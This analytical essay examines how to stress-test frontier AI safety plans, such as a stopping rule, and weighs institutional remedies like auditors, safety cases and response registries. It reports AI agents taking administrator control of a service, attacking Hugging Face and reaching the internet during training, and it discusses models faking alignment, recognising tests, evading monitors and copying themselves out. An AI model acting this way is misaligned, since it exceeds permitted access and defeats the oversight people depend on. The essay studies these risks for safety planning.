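A planner could apply the remaining steps to the promise of computing power. The promise is clearly vulnerable, since OpenAI probably broke a similar one to its Superalignment team within a year. One signpost would be the share of alignment researchers' requests for computing power that Google turns down. To make the assumption more likely to hold, Google could put the reserve under someone who doesn't run a product. To prepare for the assumption failing, Google could pay for alignment research elsewhere.

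People may disagree about whether they have passed a signpost. In an exchange quoted in *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic points to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as fairly sudden jumps in capability. A defender of the plan replies that these fit its definition of continuous progress, because a release can look like a jump to users when its developer saw gradual improvement. The defender admits that the assumption of continuous progress could be wrong. Google could avoid this argument during a crisis by setting a number in advance, such as the largest acceptable gain between two successive internal tests.

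Dickens thinks the whole plan fails if any of the eight conditions does. That is probably too strong, because some safeguards would still help, and he notes that Google has a second line of defence, limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. He recommends including more actions that work under different conditions. A plan with three independent conditions, each 80% likely to hold, has a 51% chance of working if it needs all three and a 99% chance if any one is enough.

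The support for assumption-based planning comes mostly from planners who have used it and found it helpful. No controlled study seems to have compared plans made with and without it. It is still worth trying because it takes a few days at most, and the list of assumptions it produces is useful for the other methods.

### Imagine that the plan has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a *pre-mortem* in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader announces that the project has failed and asks the team what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review.

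To test a stopping rule, the leader might say, "It is next December. Our model crossed the threshold in May, and we kept training it until August. How did that happen?" Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone. One person might write that the result arrived while the head of testing was on holiday. Another might write that the chief executive wanted a second opinion, and only the product team had time to give one. People then take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left, and the planners change the plan to deal with the most worrying ones.

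Klein blames many failures on people's reluctance to voice doubts during planning. A pre-mortem makes it easier to speak up because the boss has asked for bad news. At a company where staff fear for their jobs, it would be better to have them write down why the plan might fail on unsigned paper, and have an outsider read out the answers.

Klein cites a 1989 study as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. This seems to overstate the result, because the participants explained imaginary events, so nobody could check whether their reasons were correct. The study is better evidence that people think of more reasons, or more detailed ones, when they treat the outcome as certain.

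In a more relevant experiment in 2010, Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A chapter on the method, *The premortem*, reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. That group may have improved the plan or reassured itself too easily. A company should therefore judge a pre-mortem by what changes in the plan, and pay little attention to how confident the team feels afterwards.

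### Trace each order through the organisation

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more thorough method. Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents happen when control over a process is inadequate. That control can come from a board or a regulator as well as a computer program. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages.

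The analyst first lists the losses nobody would accept and the conditions that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, she considers four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, she works out what could make a sensible person act in each of those ways.

The order to stop is a good example. Three of the four ways describe something that happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026:

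| How an order to stop can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop |
| Giving it causes harm | A stop also switches off the monitoring, while some agents are still running (invented) |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff began stopping the runs on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |
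| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day |

The final stage is the most useful for finding organisational causes. On 27 June the responders apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of a service the day before. A designer could therefore require every such alert to include a list of what the agents now control. But it is easy to fit categories to an incident after reading the report on it, so the example illustrates the method and doesn't prove that an analyst would have found these problems in May.

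The best evidence that STPA finds real problems comes from a trial at Google. According to Mylius, two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service, and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good return on the effort, but the estimate is Google's own, was made with hindsight, and concerns keeping a service running.

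Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that might try to leak a company's secret code. One unsafe action he examined was staff delaying the system's shutdown after such an attempt. He concludes that the method finds causes that a less structured analysis could miss. This is plausible, but no second team analysed the same system without STPA for comparison.

Frontier developers have barely used it so far. Their safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but, as Mylius notes, describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise finds that the use of established methods of this kind in frontier AI remains comparatively limited.

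Researchers have started to apply STPA to organisations as well as machines. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses it to map AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers, drawing on public registers of algorithms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) covers failures of governance and organisational structure, but deliberately does not address whether anyone should train more capable systems. An analyst can therefore use STPA to check whether an order to stop would work, but not whether the company chose the right threshold.

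STPA works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used it on technologies such as aircraft, where nobody disputes that a crash is bad, but that people often disagree about what counts as harm from AI. This matters less for a stopping rule, because "training continued after the model crossed the threshold" is a clear enough loss to start from.

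### Rehearse the decision

In a tabletop exercise, people act out their response to an invented crisis. RAND has a format that takes two hours and needs no preparation from the players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, each with 10 to 16 players, who took the parts of the American president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, they faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

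A frontier developer could use the same format for its stopping rule. In the first turn, a test result is close to the threshold and the launch is nine days away. In the second, another team has repeated the test and got a worse result, but a rival has just released its own model. The facilitator asks each player to write down a decision privately before anyone speaks, then notes what information they ask for and how long they take to agree. The people who would make the real decision should play, because a deputy's choice is weak evidence of what the chief executive would do. For companies with less time, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about an invented AI system.

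Exercises like these are good at revealing gaps in preparation. Players told Smith and colleagues that the United States had not worked out how to find and shut down compromised systems, or built the ability to do so. The players also wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model that the government had backed and paid for. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is some support for choosing signposts in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of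 how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had made a mistake, and Fukushima's regulators had a similar reason not to act.

The largest published set of lessons about AI companies comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams playing companies usually stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Those close to winning tended to ignore safety until the end, or tried to get somebody else to pay for it.

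In a few games the players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would keep the agreement, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity said no. The players' earlier work on verification determined how easy cheating was. Games in which players paused before reaching human-level AI often ended better.

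These results are suggestive, but the designers built some of them into the game. Under its rules, companies race ahead unless governments act early, so unsurprisingly governments usually fell behind. The paper reports the impressions of three people, who also designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Most players were young, educated and fairly well off, and came from Europe or North America. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so a group of researchers may well be bad at playing a chief executive.

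Players in an exercise know that it is a game. Halting an imaginary training run loses them nothing, while halting a real one might lose their company billions of dollars. So if a company's executives order a stop in an exercise, that is only weak evidence that they would do so in reality. But if they don't order one even when they have nothing to lose, the company has a serious problem.

Girven, writing for RAND's centre on advanced AI, described the purpose of its AI exercises as preparedness, not prediction. RAND had by then run 52 of them across nine scenarios. Preparedness is the right use for exercises, but good evidence that they improve what people do in a later crisis is hard to find. Studies of emergency exercises in hospitals, for example, have mostly measured whether participants felt better prepared.

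### Raise the alarm without warning

An unannounced drill avoids some of these problems because the people involved think it is real. The organiser chooses one part of the plan and prepares a realistic signal, such as a test result well over the threshold. Only two or three people know it is a drill, and any of them can call it off if it becomes dangerous or too expensive. They record when each person received the signal and how that person responded. Someone from outside the chain then compares the staff's reports with the original logs. The company fixes whatever went wrong and runs the drill again.

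The people being tested can easily find out in advance what a test will involve. In June 2003 guards at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, beat mock attackers in all four parts of an exercise, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. A manager became suspicious because the guards had done too well. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that some of them had seen the simulations beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. Re-checking helps to catch unreliable results, as in Gujarat, where second readings exposed what the auditors had made up.

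Drills can reveal failures that don't show up in ordinary records. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Travellers and screeners had little reason to notice how much was being missed, because hardly anyone was trying to bring down an aircraft. But finding a fault doesn't fix it, and screeners reportedly still missed around 80% of such items when tested again two years later.

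Frequent drills can also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another drill. This could happen to a team that gets one real alarm a year and eleven from drills. The company can limit this problem by requiring staff to finish the whole response before they find out whether the alarm was real. That is feasible for OpenAI's 30-minute rule on suspected breaches. It would be very expensive for a stop to flagship training, so the company would have to rely mostly on tabletop exercises there.

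### The stopping rule, link by link

The five methods together suggest a way to test each of the stopping rule's seven links:

| Assumption | Likely failure | Sign to watch for | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs the test | Nobody notices that it is due, or a launch date cuts it short | Each model gets fewer days of testing than the team requested | Give staff the records of an old training run and ask when a test was due |
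| Someone reads the result correctly | Staff call an unclear result safe because it resembles the last one | Nearly all unclear results end up below the threshold | Mix an altered result that is over the threshold with genuine old ones |
| The result reaches the person who can decide | A summary leaves out the doubts, or the team doesn't realise that the result matters | Executives can't describe the last worrying result | Plant a worrying result and time its journey |
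| That person orders a stop | The executive asks for proof of danger | Requests for "one more test" follow only bad results | Run a tabletop exercise with the real executive, unclear evidence and a launch two days away |
| Staff obey | Work continues as an "exception" or under another name | The list of exceptions grows | Stop one small run without warning and check the computer logs |
| The stop holds while rivals continue | The company restarts before it has fixed the problem | Someone sets the restart date before the conditions for restarting | Run a tabletop exercise covering six months, with a rival's launch in the third week |
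| An outsider can check it | The company chooses what the outsider sees | It refuses or delays more requests | Give an outsider a week to confirm a past pause from original records |

Some of these drills interrupt work so briefly that a company could repeat them every month. For example, it could plant a result among its test reports, and would learn a lot from seeing where people stopped passing it on. The results of the six-month exercise need more caution, because no frontier developer has yet stopped for that long while its rivals carried on.

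Suppose each of the seven links holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. This figure and those in the calculations that follow are invented for illustration. The chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For the whole rule to hold 95% of the time, each link would have to hold about 99.3% of the time.

A single weak link matters more than several slightly imperfect ones. If the executive would order a stop only half the time and the other six links each still work 95% of the time, the rule holds about 37% of the time. Raising one of the good links to 99% improves this to about 38%, while raising the executive's link to 80% improves it to about 59%. A company may keep improving its tests because it knows how to, even though strengthening the executive's link would help more.

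The average can also hide how often the rule fails when it is most needed. Suppose a fifth of cases involve heavy pressure, such as a rival about to launch. Each link fails 17% of the time in those cases and 2% of the time otherwise, so it still fails 5% of the time on average. The rule holds about 75% of the time overall, slightly more often than before, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. But under pressure it holds only about 27% of the time. A company could therefore have an excellent record from quiet years and still be likely to fail the first time a rival is about to launch.

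### Backups that fail together

A company can add backups in case one safeguard fails. For example, a safety team, a board committee and an outside evaluator might each be able to block a dangerous release. If each independently fails to do so 10% of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases.

Now suppose that all three are under the same pressure. In the fifth of cases with heavy pressure each fails 40% of the time, and otherwise each fails 2.5% of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. But the chance that all three fail together is now

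0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ ≈ 0.0128,

or about 13 in 1,000. Nobody who checked each layer's average record separately would see that the plan had become thirteen times as likely to fail.

A fourth layer under the same pressure would reduce the figure to about 5 in 1,000. The company would do better to keep three layers and replace one with a body that fails 10% of the time whether or not there is pressure, which would reduce the figure to about 3 in 1,000. The replacement helps because it doesn't get worse when the others do, even though it is no more reliable on average. An evaluator whose income depends on the developer would be a poor choice.

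Technical safeguards can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten techniques each failed 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, they would do so 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see which would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three of the cheapest techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. These were rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, rewarding it for answers that an AI prefers, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could each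 defeat all three.

Techniques with different weaknesses would often place a greater burden on developers. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies would be unlikely to choose it. A company under production pressure will tend to pick the least burdensome techniques, and so may end up with several safety layers that fail together. Dung and Mai also found a promising combination that would be moderately burdensome. It pairs debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

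This analysis rests on the two authors' reasoning about each technique, and they call it exploratory. It is inconsistent in places. For example, their table lists a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and testing, which might fail for different reasons. Any developer listing its safeguards should still answer their main question, which is what single event could defeat several of them.

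### Replacing invented numbers

These calculations are useful for comparing changes to a plan, but they can't show how safe it is. If seven independent links each hold 90% of the time, the rule holds about 48% of the time. If each holds 99% of the time, the rule holds about 93% of the time. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures for a frontier developer. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the plan. An analyst who assumes each link holds 95% of the time will get about 70% with seven links, but about 36% after splitting the same plan into twenty.

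Drills can slowly replace some of the guesses with evidence. A company would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that a link holds at least 95% of the time. It could run that many drills with planted test results in a year or two, but it could never test the chief executive's decision to stop a flagship model that often. That estimate will remain a guess, so an analyst should try both an optimistic and a pessimistic figure to see whether the advice changes. If the same link looks weakest either way, the company can work on that link first without a more exact estimate.

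### When the test becomes paperwork

A stress test can also become a document that people produce because somebody requires it, as the Nimrod's safety case did. This is especially likely if the staff who wrote the plan also test it, since they gain nothing by finding a flaw.

Even a good test is useful only if someone acts on the results. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The exercise revealed many of the problems the city would face, but a lack of money delayed some of the follow-up work. The plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later.

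A company can guard against this by giving each problem an owner and a deadline, and by having the outside evaluator check whether it was fixed. It should also record what changed after each test. If five tests in a row have led to no changes, the plan may be very good, or the tests may be too easy. The company can find out which by putting a serious flaw into a copy of the plan, such as an alert that goes to someone who has left, and giving the copy to the testers without mentioning the flaw. If they miss it, their approval of the real plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

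## Proposals for safety plans that must rely on imperfect institutions

If a stress test shows that a plan depends on a chief executive who probably wouldn't order a stop, planners have to decide how to respond. Researchers and developers have made six main proposals, each of which makes a plan less dependent on one institution by relying more on another.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who still has to do their job |
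|---|---|---|
| Repair safety culture inside developers | Drift, and warnings that nobody passes on | The developer's leaders |
| Fund auditors and accident investigators separately | Companies that check their own work | The auditors, and whoever appoints and pays them |
| Make binding decisions in advance | Leaders who change their minds under pressure | Whoever reads the test result or judges the safety argument |
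| Prepare shared responses | Improvised reactions after prevention fails | Companies and agencies that promised to act |
| Plan for a careless developer | Leaders who make little effort | A few employees, and managers who put up with them |
| Don't build the most dangerous systems yet | Developers that aren't fit to handle them | Governments able to enforce a halt |

### Can a company change its habits in time?

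Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, argued in 2023 that a popular plan for AI alignment is much harder for an organisation to carry out than it sounds. In this plan, each model helps to align a slightly more capable one, and the company checks at every step whether the next model is safe to run. Arnold thought that even if this were technically possible, it would fail unless everyone with power at the company saw being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. That includes engineers, who could resign and take what they know to a less careful rival.

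Some of the obstacles Arnold describes are mundane. Staff who don't know what they would do during a pause worry about losing their jobs, so discussing one becomes awkward and managers put it off. Arnold had the impression that people at AI companies ranked this kind of reliability among their top seven priorities. He thinks it has to be in the top three, because companies usually drop the rest.

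Culture may also change too slowly. Arnold cites Genesis, a group of hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of effort by its managers. He isn't sure he believes the figures. Even if they are right, the improvement took about as long as OpenAI took to get from its first GPT model to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's handling of two incidents in 2026 suggests that public embarrassment can change a team's habits within months. In June, its on-call staff saw agents misusing an internal service and advised that the run could continue. In September, a model reached the internet during training. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped the run. These are the company's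 own figures, and they don't show that the team will still respond this way after several quiet years, which is when NASA's reforms after *Challenger* wore away.

Sceptics are largely right that good safety cultures mostly exist where a regulator insists on them, as in aviation and nuclear power, but rules alone tend to produce grudging compliance. A former worker at a biology laboratory told Arnold that lab leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can get. Without waiting for a regulator or a new culture, a developer could start by letting any employee halt work that looks dangerous, as sailors can on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. It could also copy chip companies, which often employ at least as many people to look for faults in a chip as to design it.

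### Auditors with their own money

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and what it does with models it hasn't released. An audit limited to released products would have missed the model that led the attack on Hugging Face six months later.

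Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best of what outside assessors do now, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The leading companies should soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

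Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its agents. An auditor who takes most things on trust might read a description of the monitor and test it on one model. A more demanding auditor would compare the monitor's logs with the company's computing records to look for unmonitored agents. Either result could be out of date within weeks, so the paper proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

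To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm. It is vaguer about who should pay auditors, saying only that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring. An obvious candidate is a central fund like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial.

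The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Listed companies and brokers have to fund the board, so none of them can cut off its money. The board estimated that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately inspects many risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, auditors seem to need oversight even in a mature profession, and two decades of it have not made them reliable.

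Accident investigators should be separate from auditors, because an auditor who approved a safeguard has a reason to play down its failure. The National Transportation Safety Board gets its budget from Congress and can investigate without an invitation. METR and Redwood needed an invitation from OpenAI, and the terms kept them from examining how the company had responded to its warnings.

The main doubt about these proposals is whether outsiders can know enough. The paper partly supports this doubt, since auditors who can't reach AAL-4 can't be sure that a company isn't deceiving them. It responds that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Outsiders with the right records can establish whether a monitor was running in August. Judging whether a new kind of model is dangerous will be much harder, both for them and for the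 developer's own staff.

Auditors also rely on published research, which itself has too few independent checks. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, which journals, funders and laboratories could use to score papers. Its guiding idea is that evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the potential harm is worse or harder to undo. The code makes safety claims easier for others to check, but doesn't certify that a system is safe. It also has four levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

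Navaie tried the scoring on eight papers, which scored close to zero on setting out their uncertainties systematically and quantifying the remaining risk, although most alignment papers do discuss their limitations in words. If only one research group adopts the code, it will publish more slowly than its rivals, which Navaie accepts is a problem. A large funder could solve much of this problem by requiring everyone it funds to follow the code.

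### Deciding before the pressure starts

A company can also try to commit itself in advance, most simply with an automatic trigger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule still needs a person to pause the work, but in September 2026 the company recommended a system that automatically calls someone and pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Such a system will stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs a year, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches all 10 but also raises false alarms on 2% of the others, or about 200 runs, so about 95% of its alarms are false. The company could easily tolerate this if each alarm paused a run for an hour, but it would soon abolish the rule if each one halted flagship training for a month. Mengesha likewise warns that false alarms create pressure to relax standards. Automatic stops therefore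 suit small, reversible pauses. A person needs to decide on bigger stops, preferably under a rule that work stays halted until they do.

Stops can also delay safety research. During OpenAI's pause in August, many workloads had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of this work had stopped too. Any automatic rule should probably give safety work similar priority, although teams could then start labelling other projects as safety work.

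Another way to bind a company is to require a safety case before it can continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

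The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block progress if this recognition passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's use inside or outside the company would need a separate safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

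By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. But somebody has to be able to reject a bad case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company is now rewriting, its leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. The people with most to lose from a delay could therefore accept a weak argument. The Nimrod's safety case shows that such a document can provide little assurance. OpenAI's unalterable transcripts would at least let an outsider check the argument against what the agents did.

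Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Developers would agree on capability thresholds, and each would show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed one. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

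The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had already committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national rules based on capability. OpenAI was more cautious about international standards, which would not automatically require licences or approval before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

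Penalties for breaking a promise could make it more credible. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when one of their declared triggers is met. The bond would have to be enormous. If a company expects to gain $2 billion by continuing, and there is a 25% chance that anyone can prove it ignored the trigger, only a bond of more than $8 billion would deter it. A large bond also gives the company a reason to avoid tests that might show a trigger has been met, or to write triggers so vague that nothing meets them. An outside body would therefore have to run the tests and approve the wording.

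The penalty should also apply when a company weakens its rule just before it would take effect. One solution would be to require companies to give a year's notice before weakening a rule. Under that requirement, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pledge to pause, but outsiders would have had a year to respond.

### Preparing for the day prevention fails

Mengesha's main proposal is about what happens after a dangerous model has escaped or caused harm. He points out that even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every danger. Developers' policies contain a good deal about prevention, but much less about how developers would coordinate with each other and with governments when it fails.

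One proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The registry would look for gaps between the plans. Some filings could stay confidential.

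In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of the developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Suppose the cloud company plans to shut down the servers when a government agency tells it to, the agency plans to wait for advice from the developer, and the developer plans to investigate for a week before telling anyone. Each plan might look sensible on its own, but together they would give the model a week to spread.

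Mengesha also expects the registry to help with prevention, because people take fewer precautions when they don't know what others will do. He cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to collectively contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. They cooperated much less when they were unsure how much was enough. The registry would reduce uncertainty about other organisations' plans, but not about how dangerous a model is, so the experiments support only part of his argument.

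Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they couldn't or wouldn't carry out, but argues that an imperfect system that starts soon is better than a perfect one that starts late. He says a country or a few companies could begin without a global agreement, using some scenarios, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. His approach seems right, provided the exercises check whether organisations can carry out the plans they filed.

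It is harder to know whether planning for failure would make companies more willing to risk it. Some people have argued that seat belts make drivers more reckless, but a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives and found no significant sign of this effect. Mengesha says that preparing for failure doesn't weaken the case for prevention, which he thinks still matters most for the risk of human extinction.

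One of his incentives could still weaken prevention. He suggests that regulators might treat companies with better response plans more leniently, which could let a company skip some precautions because it has a good plan. Regulators could avoid this by requiring the plan but giving no credit for it when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For harms that nobody could recover from, a response plan can't replace prevention.

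### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers a more pessimistic situation in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). People who discuss safety cases usually assume a very careful company. He takes this to mean one whose AIs have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of use, or less than 5% if a model tries hard to get round the safeguards. He expects competition to prevent most developers from being this careful.

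He then imagines a company in a great hurry, whose leaders talk about AI risk but do little about it. Ten employees take the danger seriously. They can gather evidence that might change their leaders' minds, put safeguards in place and do alignment research, but they have hardly any influence. Their safeguards must use few resources and cause colleagues almost no trouble, because the company will remove anything that slows others down. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop these ideas, later set out four plans for different amounts of political will. The least hopeful plan assumes a company much like this one.

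Outsiders can also help. If the careless company is ahead of its rivals, Shlegeris thinks the more responsible companies should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the careless one can easily adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce the risks from their own models. He also wants researchers to develop inexpensive safeguards while there is still time.

A critic commenting on Shlegeris's post replies that almost anything useful disturbs someone else's work, since even asking another team for information takes up its time. The critic would also guess that the ten have 0.3% of the company's computing power, rather than the 3% Shlegeris sometimes imagines. Another commenter thinks 3% is probably more than OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. In the earlier example, that promise came to 5 units a year, while 3% of the company's later 400 units would be 12. A company that didn't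 deliver the promised 5 units seems unlikely to keep a promise of 12.

The critic accepts that the ten could probably monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact, since this would inconvenience few people. OpenAI lacked this safeguard for much of its research before the Hugging Face attack. Shlegeris's supporters add that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. All ten would also need to keep their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and losing three people would seriously weaken a group of ten, whatever the reason.

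A careless company could also point to its ten employees as proof that it takes safety seriously. Shlegeris thinks the ten could still reduce the risk substantially, and he usually advises worried staff not to leave a company that has few people like them. This advice is reasonable if the employees can install safeguards. If managers turn down every request, the ten are mostly improving the company's reputation and might do more good at a rival or an audit firm.

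### Not building it yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks that only an adequate project should build the most dangerous systems. In a document written in 2017 and published in 2022, he listed six conditions for adequacy. Such a project needs trustworthy people in command, the ability to keep its research secret, and security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the code. It also needs a credible commitment to the common good, enough resources, and people who expect alignment to be extremely hard and have the power to act on that.

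Current developers would struggle to meet these conditions. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and in 2023 OpenAI's board couldn't enforce its most important decision. Arnold's argument also supports this conclusion, because he thinks that a company whose staff aren't ready to stop is in effect planning to cause a catastrophe. But his advice is milder, as he tells founders to keep their company small until they trust its culture, and tells large companies to start changing theirs now.

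The main objection to this proposal is that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will set the pace, which was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. Yudkowsky's answer is that everyone has to stop. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares called for an international ban enforced by governments. The plan would then no longer rely on AI companies behaving well, but governments would have to agree to a ban and keep to it for years, and so far they have mostly settled for voluntary accords. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would help with enforcement, but better algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous models with much less computing power.

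Someone would also have to decide when an institution had become adequate. An organisation can't show that it handles a superhuman system safely without having one. It could show that it fixes faults found in drills, protects employees who report problems, and follows its rules on weaker models for several years. That would be some evidence, but people who expect superhuman systems to behave quite differently from weaker ones could reasonably ask for more.

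### A task with no end date

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argues against treating the arrival of very powerful AI as a test that humanity will pass or fail, as most of these proposals do. He expects powerful AI to spread to many owners, some of them malicious or reckless, as other important technologies have. He compares it with nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the alignment problem for that technology, since it reliably makes electricity or destroys cities as its users wish, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war.

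Casper, who also co-wrote the auditing paper, therefore wants people who work on AI safety to focus on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation. His argument implies that planners should ask who will pay for an auditor or a safety team in twenty years, when the public may have lost interest.

Readers raised two good objections. One reader compared alignment methods with the equipment of high-security biology laboratories, which was worth inventing even though some laboratories don't use it. Casper replied that he doesn't oppose alignment research, but thinks AI companies give it more attention than its usefulness justifies. Another reader expected the hard period to last a few decades at most, because systems much more intelligent than people would transform today's institutions or help solve their problems. Casper thinks ordinary institutions are unlikely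 to lose control in this way.

Nobody can settle that second dispute yet, but it affects how to spend money now. A quick fix that later decays may be good enough if the next five years decide everything, but not if Casper is right. *Columbia* shows what can happen to reforms that nobody maintains.

### Where the proposals help or hinder each other

Auditors and binding rules are each weak without the other, because a company can ignore an auditor's findings if no rule requires it to act on them, and can easily avoid a penalty if it runs the test that triggers it. A response registry could supply the missing instructions for the hours after a stop, and its exercises would give staff practice in passing on bad news. A halt of several years would give slow reforms, such as changing a culture or training auditors, time to take effect.

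Penalties can discourage people from reporting problems. Pilots report their mistakes partly because they can usually avoid punishment, whereas an engineer whose report could lose her company $8 billion will be under great pressure to keep quiet. A company should therefore lose bond money for ignoring a trigger, but never for reporting one. Even then, managers may prefer not to hear about ambiguous results.

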